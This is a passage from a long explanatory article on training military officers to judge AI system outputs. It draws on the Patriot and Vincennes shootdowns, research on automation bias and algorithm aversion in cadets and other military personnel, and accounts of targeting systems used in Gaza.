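# Ethics and judgement training for military officers who work with AI systems

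## Officers, AI systems and the decisions they share

Ethics and judgement training for officers who work with AI systems is a branch of professional military education. It prepares officers to use software and machines that recommend or take action in military tasks, and to take responsibility for the results. These systems range from those that only advise a staff to those that can steer or fire without waiting for an order. The training draws on psychological research into how people supervise automation and the much older teaching of military ethics and the law of war.

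The subject's central problems are older than present-day AI. Writers often contrast two disasters. They say that in 2003 the crews of American Patriot missile batteries trusted their computers and shot down friendly aircraft, whereas in 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner although the ship's own data did not support what they believed about it. The official inquiries support the account of the Patriot crews fairly well, but the account of the Vincennes only in part.

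### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, explains that it can run in semi-automatic mode, where a person must authorise it to fire, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless a person stops it. Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, in crowded airspace, where targets are far easier to misidentify.

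Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. The British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have, and that an ordinary descent fitted them (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). The US Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

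The battery crew's trust in the machine was only one of the causes the board identified. The Tornado's transponder should have identified the aircraft as friendly by answering the battery's coded radio challenge, but it had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted challenge. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew saw little of the wider air picture. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's own investigation found that the battery crew had followed the existing procedures and rules.

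After the first shooting, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the control stations stayed in automatic mode. The second shooting happened under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the officer directing the battalion's fire told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the control stations were in automatic mode, this made the first available launcher fire. The interceptor searched for a missile but found and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thinks the recommendation relied on hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and their superiors encouraged.

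The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of advisers to the Pentagon, judged that the largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war. Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken shootings amounted to only about one per 20,000 sorties, but they made up 18 per cent of the eleven engagements by US units.

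Hawley (2007) traces the errors further back in an earlier study, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it). Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but the information never reached operator training. The Army's inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". Hawley finds that the crews relied too heavily on the system, but warns against putting too much of the blame on them, because designers, trainers and commanders had made the decisive choices years earlier.

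### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield the Iranian military shared with civil traffic. Seven minutes later two of the cruiser's missiles hit the airliner, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded the airliner climbing steadily inside a civil air corridor and transmitting a transponder code of the kind airliners use, but the captain had heard that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards him and gaining speed.

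The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs how an operator mistook the airliner for an F-14. The operator selected the aircraft on his identification equipment as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his display moved with the airliner, but the equipment kept interrogating the zone over the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, with the atmosphere that day carrying its signal unusually far. The operator saw a military code appear briefly and announced an F-14. Aegis never attached that code to the airliner's track.

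From then on the team heard what it expected. The man reporting the air picture began to call out a falling altitude while his own console showed a rising one. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously bends new data to fit it. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of his shipmates. One officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the engagement went on. The large screens the commanders were watching could not show altitude in real time.

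Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had taken his information from the combat system alone. The crew's false belief about the aircraft began when one operator relied too heavily on a stray equipment reading, and key people did not look at the data that contradicted it. Aegis gave them no identification of the aircraft to overrule. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked. The inquiry therefore does not support the account in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which states that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output.

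The senior reviewers also disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, given the gun battle, the unanswered warnings and the few minutes available. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and calibrated reliance

*Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads people to make *commission errors*, when they follow wrong advice from a machine, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado, and *omission errors*, when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a watch officer who stops scanning the horizon because the warning system is quiet will miss anything the sensors fail to detect.

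*Algorithm aversion* means rejecting machine advice that should be followed. Kahn and colleagues note that people may do this even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable. A commander who abandons a route-planning tool after one bad route, even though its record is better than his staff's, would be a clearer example than the Vincennes.

*Calibrated reliance* means trusting a system as far as its accuracy in the present conditions warrants. To judge how far to trust Patriot, for example, an officer needs to know what else is in the sky as well as the software's error rate. If the software caught every real missile and wrongly labelled one friendly sortie in 20,500 as a missile, then over Iraq, with nine missiles and 41,000 sorties, it would produce nine true labels and two false ones, so nearly one label in five would be wrong. In an attack with 500 missiles and only 2,000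 friendly sorties, the expected number of false labels from the same software would fall to about 0.1, and an operator could believe almost every label.

### The systems an officer meets

The simplest AI systems label objects in images. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, applied computer vision to drone video so that analysts would not have to search every frame for vehicles and people. The officer sees a box with a label that may be wrong.

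A *decision-support system* gives people information, predictions or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, combines computer vision with data from many sources to help find and identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match, with only twenty people, a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Ukraine's Delta gathers battlefield sensor data in a similar way, and the Israeli military has controversially used Gospel and Lavender to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of Lavender's operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong,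 and that its use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, the most important decision was which confidence levels to accept, and officers made it before the system produced any names.

Autonomous vehicles move without a crew or a remote driver. Sea Hunter, an experimental US Navy vessel, can hold a course and keep clear of other ships with nobody aboard. Once activated, an *autonomous weapon system* can select and attack targets without further human action. Patriot in automatic mode already fits that description, even though an operator can intervene.

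Language-model assistants are the newest AI systems that officers work with. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal through which its staff can use commercial language models for drafting, summarising and research. A radar operator who doubts a track can interrogate it again, but an officer reading a model's well-written intelligence summary may have no reason to doubt a false sentence, because it looks just like the true ones around it.

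Military writing often calls such systems "teammates". Robert Work, as US Deputy Secretary of Defense, promoted "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming", and West Point teaches its cadets "human–machine teaming". Defenders of the word can point to a real division of labour that people have to learn to coordinate. The objection is that a machine, unlike a human teammate, has no duties to the others and nobody can punish it. The Vincennes adviser defended his trust in the altitude reports by saying he had worked with these people and knew they were reliable. He was wrong, but the people he trusted had duties to him and to the ship. Calling software a teammate encourages the same trust in something that has no such duties.

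### What officers decide

In both disasters, junior operators read many of the displays, but officers had arranged their work. The captain of the Vincennes had moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him, which left an inexperienced man coordinating the air picture. Crist thought this removed a check on the information, though he did not think the captain could have foreseen it. In 2003, commanders chose to leave Patriot in automatic mode with its launchers on standby. An officer who works with an AI system decides, or helps to decide, whether to use it, in which mode, who must confirm its output, and how long a crew may wait before acting, and often then gives the order as well.

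Kuennen (2023), in *Developing Leaders of Character for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, gives reasons why responsibility falls on officers in particular. A commission carries the authority of the state. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, can hold commanders liable for war crimes by their subordinates (in the usual formulation, when they knew or should have known and failed to act). Officers also belong to a profession that serves the public, much as doctors do. Finally, in practice, an AI system spreads responsibility over developers, buyers, analysts and operators, but the commander keeps the final say over its use. Kuennen describes a 2022 workshop in Texas where cadets, philosophers and airmen discussed a fictional strike in which a target-identification tool had contributed to civilian deaths. After the group had spent half an hour discussing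 who was most responsible, a young officer answered, as if it were obvious, "The commander." This answer is hard to accept when the commander could not have foreseen the fault, a difficulty philosophers call the responsibility gap.

### What the older teaching covers

Officers have long studied just war theory, which separates the justice of going to war (a just cause, a legitimate authority, war as a last resort) from just conduct within it. Most officers will only decide questions of conduct. The law of armed conflict makes many principles of just conduct into legal duties. Officers must distinguish combatants from civilians, refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and take feasible precautions, including checking what the target is. Rules of engagement are orders from a government or commander that set out when forces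 may fire, often more narrowly than the law does. After an Iraqi attack on USS Stark in 1987, revised American rules made clear to captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing.

Officer training aims to form character as well as teach rules. Kuennen points out that drill, uniforms and customs have always served to build habits such as discipline and courage. Ethics courses commonly add three families of moral theory. Deontology judges acts by rules and duties, consequentialism judges them by outcomes, and virtue ethics is concerned with what a person of good character is like.

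All of this still applies, but it doesn't cover how officers should treat a machine's output. The inquiries into the Vincennes and the Tornado both found that the people who fired had complied with their rules of engagement. The rules set out what they could do to a hostile contact. To determine whether the contact was hostile, they relied on a display or on a colleague who was supposed to be reading one.

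Some technical instruction would have helped to fill that gap, but it does not teach an officer when to stop and check, or how to contradict a confident colleague with a minute left. The operator on the Vincennes needed to know that his interrogation zone did not follow the aircraft, and the officer directing Patriot fire needed to remember what "ready" meant in automatic mode. But the air-warfare adviser, in Crist's words an "experienced and highly qualified officer", already knew how to read his console. He did not look at it while men were shouting reports and the captain was waiting for a recommendation.

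Kuennen makes a related argument from moral psychology. He says ethical behaviour requires sensitivity to what is at stake, judgement, motivation and character, and that a rule can at best supply the judgement. He therefore wants officers to discuss hard cases, practise with AI tools in realistic conditions and be reminded regularly of their obligations. He gives reasons for this proposal but offers no trial in which such training changed how officers used AI tools.

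Hawley is more pessimistic about what any training can do. After the 2003 shootings, the Army began to teach Patriot crews how to question the system's classifications and added incidents like those from Iraq to their exercises, though it did not lengthen the training by much. But people are bad at staying alert for hours while monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, and Hawley says it is unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for that job.

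## How soldiers respond to machine advice

Hawley's doubts are about crews who watch a machine for hours, but most of the argument over AI in war is about the moment when a person must accept or refuse a system's recommendation. Lawyers and ethicists often assume that the person will accept. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that scholars have repeated this assumption until it "risks becoming conventional wisdom", mostly without evidence from soldiers. He points out that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high.

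The assumption does have reasons behind it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that officers under pressure to decide faster may hand decisions to a system they know to be faulty, and that many lack the technical knowledge to see where it will fail. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe another motive, "moral buffering". Someone who follows a machine can share the blame with it, and so feel less guilt if the decision turns out badly.

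Researchers have tested cadets, trainee officers and Israeli military personnel. None of these groups simply did what the machine advised. However, the experiments measured different things, and some of the published figures need careful interpretation.

### Studies of the general public

The West Point experiment reuses a task from an earlier survey. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice, people with a little background relied on it too much, and over-reliance was lower among those with the most. Kahn and colleagues liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of beginners to overrate what they know.

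If the same curve holds for officers, a short introduction to AI could leave them worse at using it than no introduction. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time, rather than testing the same people before and after teaching them about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so by that measure the study also included few knowledgeable people.

Holbrook and colleagues reported more alarming results in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Members of the public saw a rapid series of images, each marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember how it had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially. They could not look at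 the marks again, so the robot's opinion was the only new information they had.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They recruited them by emailing all 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course and offering a small bonus in course points. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

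Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In five of the timed rounds, which were easier, they could see enough to work out the right answer. In the other five, the researchers hid one of the three features completely.

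In each round the participant gave an answer, usually received a recommendation, and could then change the answer or keep it. About one round in nine had no recommendation. The advice supposedly came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still being tested and trained. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random regardless of the adviser they named, so it was right about half the time.

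The cadets changed their answers less often than the civilians did, and for different reasons:

| Share of answers changed after advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| From an AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| From a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| From an extensively tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| From an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

(The paper's summary statistics give higher overall shares, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, but the ratio between the groups is similar.)

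The only statistically significant contrast within either group was that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was a machine made little difference to them. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated reliance, and it would be a sensible habit in a real unit as long as the description of the system was true. In the experiment, the "extensively tested" advice was wrong as often as the rest, so the description was no guide to its accuracy. An officer who has only a supplier's word that a system passed its tests is in much the same position as these cadets.

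Kahn and colleagues counted errors in the easier rounds with AI advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the machine's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). These totals include rounds with correct advice, where nobody could have made this error. For rounds with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3), after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it. The intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

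All of these are commission errors. The experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no second chance to answer.

### The 44 per cent who "rejected" correct advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. The figures do not support their conclusion that both groups were much more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, and that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not reduce their algorithm aversion.

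The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, 1,180 in all. In four of the nine experimental conditions, cadets received right or wrong advice from an AI algorithm, so about 524 of these rounds should have had AI advice. The 516 rounds in the calculation are therefore nearly all the rounds with AI advice, not just those in which the advice contradicted the cadet. The advice was correct in about half, or 258. If cadets really rejected correct advice in 229 rounds, they rejected it almost nine times out of ten.

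The likely explanation is that Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only when a participant switches to the recommended answer. If a cadet correctly calls an aircraft friendly, the machine agrees, and the cadet keeps the answer, the round counts as a rejection of correct advice. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, so the 229 "rejections" almost certainly include many rounds in which the cadet and the machine agreed.

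A proper measure of algorithm aversion would use only the rounds in which a cadet first got the aircraft wrong and the machine got it right. If cadets were as accurate here as in practice, there were about 59 such rounds, and they took the advice in about 29, or half. This estimate is very rough, because it would change by about twenty percentage points if chance had produced a dozen more or fewer rounds with correct advice.

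Refusing good advice may have been the more common failing, but the published rates don't establish that, nor do they establish that cadets and civilians were equally prone to it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, which is that a person may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine.

### Whether West Point's training made the difference

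Defense One (2026) reported that West Point's efforts to teach cadets about AI "seemed to work", and described automation bias in the study as trusting "a mistaken chatbot". Participants read a short recommendation that the researchers attributed to an algorithm, and did not interact with a chatbot. The study also cannot show that the teaching worked, because people were not randomly assigned to West Point. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that it did, although their conclusion leans towards training as the explanation.

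The two groups differed in many other ways. West Point selects its cadets, and they expect to use military technology in their careers. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the civilians, who came from nine countries. The civilians answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap doesn't matter much, because recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology. But they accept that the spread of AI tools since 2022 explains some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI.

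The cadets were also better at the task before they received any advice. Civilians got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, about what they would have scored by guessing. It makes sense for someone who is guessing to take advice from an apparently well-tested source, but a cadet who can recognise the wing and tail has less reason to.

The gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, which is some evidence that skill does not fully explain it. However, five practice rounds without a time limit measure skill only roughly. Skill also has two opposite effects on this kind of error, which could partly cancel out in the analysis. Skilful people have less reason to switch answers, but they more often start with a right answer that they can abandon because of bad advice.

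The analysis does not show that knowing about AI protected the cadets. On average, they scored nearly twice as high as the civilians on AI knowledge, but after accounting for which group a person belonged to, background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. This is weak evidence too, because the knowledge score came from a two-question quiz that 33 of the 236 cadets answered fully. A better test would randomly assign some cadets to take a course now and others later, then compare their errors before the second group started.

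### Trainee officers watching labelled video

In August and September 2024, Dobos and colleagues showed moving pictures to 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy and had them decide whether to shoot. Most of the trainees were in their third year, and almost half had completed a university course in military ethics.

Each trainee played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon, 500 metres from a checkpoint, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger appeared near their colleagues. They could click a mouse to shoot or hold fire until the clip ended.

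In one series of clips, a stranger came out of a cabin in civilian or military clothing, carrying a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. Some clips had no labels. Others had boxes and labels like those of Athena AI, a system that detects and names objects in video. Some of these labels were wrong. Dobos and colleagues counted a decision as correct if it complied with international humanitarian law and the trainees' orders.

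The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly, but the object the stranger was carrying did. In the cabin clips, trainees were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle (estimated coefficient −1.72, standard error 0.18).

If this coefficient is on the log-odds scale, as is usual in such models, the estimates for the higher-resolution cabin clips imply that trainees decided correctly more than 90% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 30% of the time when he had a camera, and shot him the rest of the time.

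Dobos and colleagues describe the correct choice in their scenarios as relatively obvious and suggest that the trainees relied on their own eyes. The choice seems to have been less obvious in the camera clips, which trainees often misjudged. A correct label could have helped them, but the researchers detected no benefit.

The briefing may explain this, because the researchers had told trainees that labels could be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that some trainees may have decided to ignore the labels altogether. The labels also described what was on the screen, whereas the order to fire depended on hostile intent. A trainee who read "camera" still had to judge what the person meant to do.

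The labels may also have had an effect too small for this experiment to detect. The 81 trainees made 972 decisions, which the researchers split between four statistical models. For correct labels in the higher-resolution cabin clips, the log-odds coefficient was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.21. The 95 per cent interval runs from odds of a correct decision about a third lower than the average across the three label conditions to odds about a half higher. An effect of either size would matter a great deal to people who might be shot. In the second series, the standard errors for correct labels were nearly twice as large.

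Dobos and colleagues leave open the possibility that such labels sometimes influence people. They argue that researchers should find out when this happens, since both enthusiasts and critics of military AI have assumed that it always does.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest of these studies is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Shereshevsky. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting, then ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

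The three researchers' project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, did not predict the result. People might defer to a machine because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer intelligence from human analysts because they worry about the machine's limits and about who would be accountable for its mistakes. The researchers planned to show participants simulated situations with intelligence about a target, from either AI or human analysts, and see how they responded.

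In a study described by Shereshevsky, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine, especially if the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but calls this a single study with clear limitations.

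The effect of the extra detail suggests that people objected partly because they didn't know the machine's reasons, and less because the advice came from a machine. Whether explanations improve people's decisions or just lead them to approve more recommendations is a separate question, discussed later with ways of checking a recommendation.

The comparison with human intelligence officers shows which source people preferred, but not how often they should have approved a strike. Suppose 40 of 100 proposed strikes deserve approval, and officers approve 70 when the intelligence comes from a person and 60 when it comes from a machine. They are averse to the machine by this measure, but they still trust it too much, because they approve at least 20 machine-proposed strikes that they should have refused.

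Reluctance can also be justified. A critic would need to know how reliable the targeting system was compared with the analysts before calling this reluctance algorithm aversion. An officer who asks for more evidence before approving a machine's proposal to bomb an apartment building is not necessarily biased against machines.

These results are evidence against the claim that a machine's apparent objectivity automatically makes military personnel approve more strikes. They are weaker evidence against the claim that officers in a real campaign, with superiors waiting and more targets queued, approve too many of a machine's proposals.

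### What senior officers say they would trust

In Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Paul Lushenko describes surveying officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The services will draw their generals and admirals from this group, whereas cadets and trainees will not run a headquarters for many years. He used a conjoint experiment, a survey in which the researcher randomly varies several features of an imaginary system and asks people to judge it, to estimate how much each feature contributes to their trust.

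In Brookings' *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko writes that the officers' willingness to work with AI systems depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. Kahn and colleagues give a similar summary of his work on military attitudes, some of it with the philosopher Robert Sparrow. They report that some participants trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how forces should use and oversee it.

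Lushenko also cites a 2017 article in which Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Drone operators disputed the finding. If it is right, soldiers trust a machine less when their comrades' lives depend on it, whatever they think of the technology in general.

Surveys like these help predict whether officers will accept a new system, but they are a poor guide to how an officer will respond to a particular wrong recommendation. In the West Point data, cadets averaged 0.61 for trust in AI on a scale from 0 to 1 and civilians averaged 0.59, but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. Attitudes to AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for the difference between the groups.

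Civilians and cadets differed more on whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans. Among civilians, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points. The cadets were also more likely to find AI exciting and more likely to think it dangerous, so a single "trust" score leaves out much of their attitude to AI.

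### The testimony from Gaza

The best-known evidence that officers defer too much comes from wartime accounts of Lavender, a system that identifies suspected militants. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation of it based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), the officers said that Lavender had identified up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. They described an internal assessment that about one identification in ten was wrong, a figure that no outsider has audited. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds checking each proposed target and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

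The Israeli military disputes this account. It describes Lavender as a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and says that being listed in it does not make someone a lawful target. It says analysts must investigate each of Gospel's suggestions independently and get an authorised officer's approval. The military has since told The Jerusalem Post that highly trained people make its targeting decisions (*IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*). Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reports that decisions were made within seconds. Ben Daniel (2026), however, argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.

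Six anonymous officers describe a workload that no experiment has imitated, though their accounts cannot show how a whole army behaved. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, which is about 44 officers working ten hours a day for six weeks with no days off. At 20 seconds per name, one officer working the same hours could get through the list in about three weeks. An army that wants every name reviewed quickly has to find enough reviewers, shorten the list or accept shallow checks, and junior officers don't make that choice.

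For this reason the testimony, even if accurate, is not clear evidence of automation bias. An officer may approve a target in 20 seconds because the machine seems trustworthy, or because a commander has set a pace that allows no more time. Kahn and colleagues also draw this distinction. They say that if standing procedures tell people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision high up in the organisation, not an individual operator's bias. The Patriot crews of 2003 are a similar case.

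Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that cognitive bias, system errors and the speed of the process can all distort human oversight. Training could reduce an officer's bias, but it would do little for one who knows that the check is inadequate and has 300 names to clear before the end of the shift.

### Why the results differ

The studies probably disagree partly because their participants could see different amounts of the evidence. Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory and mostly deferred to the robot when it disagreed with them. The Australian trainees had the scene in front of them, and the labels had no detectable effect on them. At West Point, Kahn and colleagues measured errors only in rounds where participants could find the answer by looking carefully. An officer who receives a target nomination built from thousands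 of intercepted calls and location records cannot check it that way, and so is in a position closer to that of Holbrook's participants.

This explanation is incomplete, however, because the Israeli participants were more cautious with the machine than with human analysts even in the situations without extra detail, where they had little chance to examine the underlying evidence. Cadets identifying aircraft made almost no distinction between the two. The stakes may explain this contrast. For the cadets, a mistake meant a wrong answer in a survey, whereas the Israeli participants were deciding on strikes that would kill civilians in the simulation.

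High stakes may not always make people cautious about machines. In the Israeli scenarios, the obvious way to avoid a disaster was to refuse the strike. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have died if they had refused the computer's advice and it was right about the missile. People who want to avoid the worst outcome may therefore reject a machine's advice to bomb a house but accept its warning of an incoming missile. None of the three experiments with military participants tested situations in which ignoring the machine's advice could put the person's own life at risk.

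The experiments also differ from real operations in time and workload. Some tasks had short time limits, but participants worked for only minutes, on one task at a time, with no incoming reports to handle. The median West Point cadet finished the whole survey in 12 minutes. A watch officer may have to assess a recommendation while talking on two radio nets at the end of a night shift, when accepting it is the easiest thing to do.

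A system's past accuracy may matter even more. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation's accuracy was constantly high than when it varied. Checking a machine that is nearly always right seems like a waste of effort. The experiments did not reproduce these conditions. At West Point the advice was wrong about half the time, and the Australian researchers warned their trainees about errors in advance. If a real system makes one mistake in 500 recommendations, an officer who gets ten a day will see a mistake about once every seven weeks.

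Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that people tend to avoid an algorithm after they have seen it make an error, even when it remains the better choice. An officer who saw a system fail badly in the first week could therefore start ignoring its advice, while another who has never noticed a failure could stop checking the same system's advice.

None of these studies followed anyone through months of routine use in war. The nearest evidence comes from civilians. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) reports that researchers at Wharton, a business school, found that people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results or using their own judgement. Officers might do the same, or their training and the seriousness of the work might prevent it.

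It will be hard to measure how accurately officers judge a system's advice in war. The researcher in an experiment knows which recommendations are wrong, but an officer in a war may approve a wrong target and never learn of the mistake, because nobody checks who was in the building. An army could use records of how often officers accept a system's advice to see whether they were becoming more compliant. To see whether they were becoming less accurate, it would also have to investigate samples of both the targets they approved and those they rejected.

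## Checking a recommendation, alone and in a staff

An officer may never learn whether an approved target was the right one, and so depends heavily on the check made beforehand. In a sound check, the officer forms a view before seeing the system's recommendation, works out what the output means, asks how the system has performed in similar conditions, looks for independent evidence, decides, and records why. Most of this takes a minute or two, but finding independent evidence can take hours, so a busy staff will be most tempted to skip that step.

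### The check, step by step

Suppose a brigade intelligence officer is watching a rural district through a drone's camera. A detector draws boxes around vehicles it classifies as hostile, and it has marked a truck parked beside a farm.

The officer should first look at the video with the boxes switched off and write down a view, such as "farm truck, fairly sure". Once the box is on the screen, the officer will find it hard to know what they would have seen without it. In the West Point experiment, everyone answered before receiving advice, so the error rates Kahn and colleagues reported are for people who had already taken this step. People who see the machine's answer straight away may do worse.

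An officer often cannot assess a truck before seeing the machine's recommendation, because nobody knows about the truck until the machine nominates it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems shape the decision before a human is involved. The officer can still decide in advance what evidence a strike on a vehicle would require, and apply that standard to the truck regardless of its score.

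The officer then has to work out what the output means. A box reading "hostile, 95%" may mean only that the truck looks like the military trucks in the software's training images. It doesn't show who is driving, or whether fighters still use the truck. A ranked list needs the same care, because the top entry is only the best of the targets the system considered. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a system that gives each target a confidence level, a list of sources and an estimate of civilian harm. An officer may have good reason to believe one of these and doubt another. For example, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a model may produce low estimates of civilian harm because its operators want them.

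After checking the system's record and other evidence, the officer can accept the recommendation, reject it or wait. Waiting carries little risk while the truck is parked, but it would have looked far more dangerous to the crew that shot down the Tornado.

Officers should record their first view, what the system showed, the other evidence, and why they agreed or disagreed with the system. An entry that says only "Concur with system" gives a later reviewer nothing to examine. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, wants operators, commanders and legal advisers to document their decisions in a form that outsiders can review. Officers could also use their own records to see how often they changed their minds to agree with the system and, where the truth came out, whether they should have.

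### What a confidence score means in a particular place

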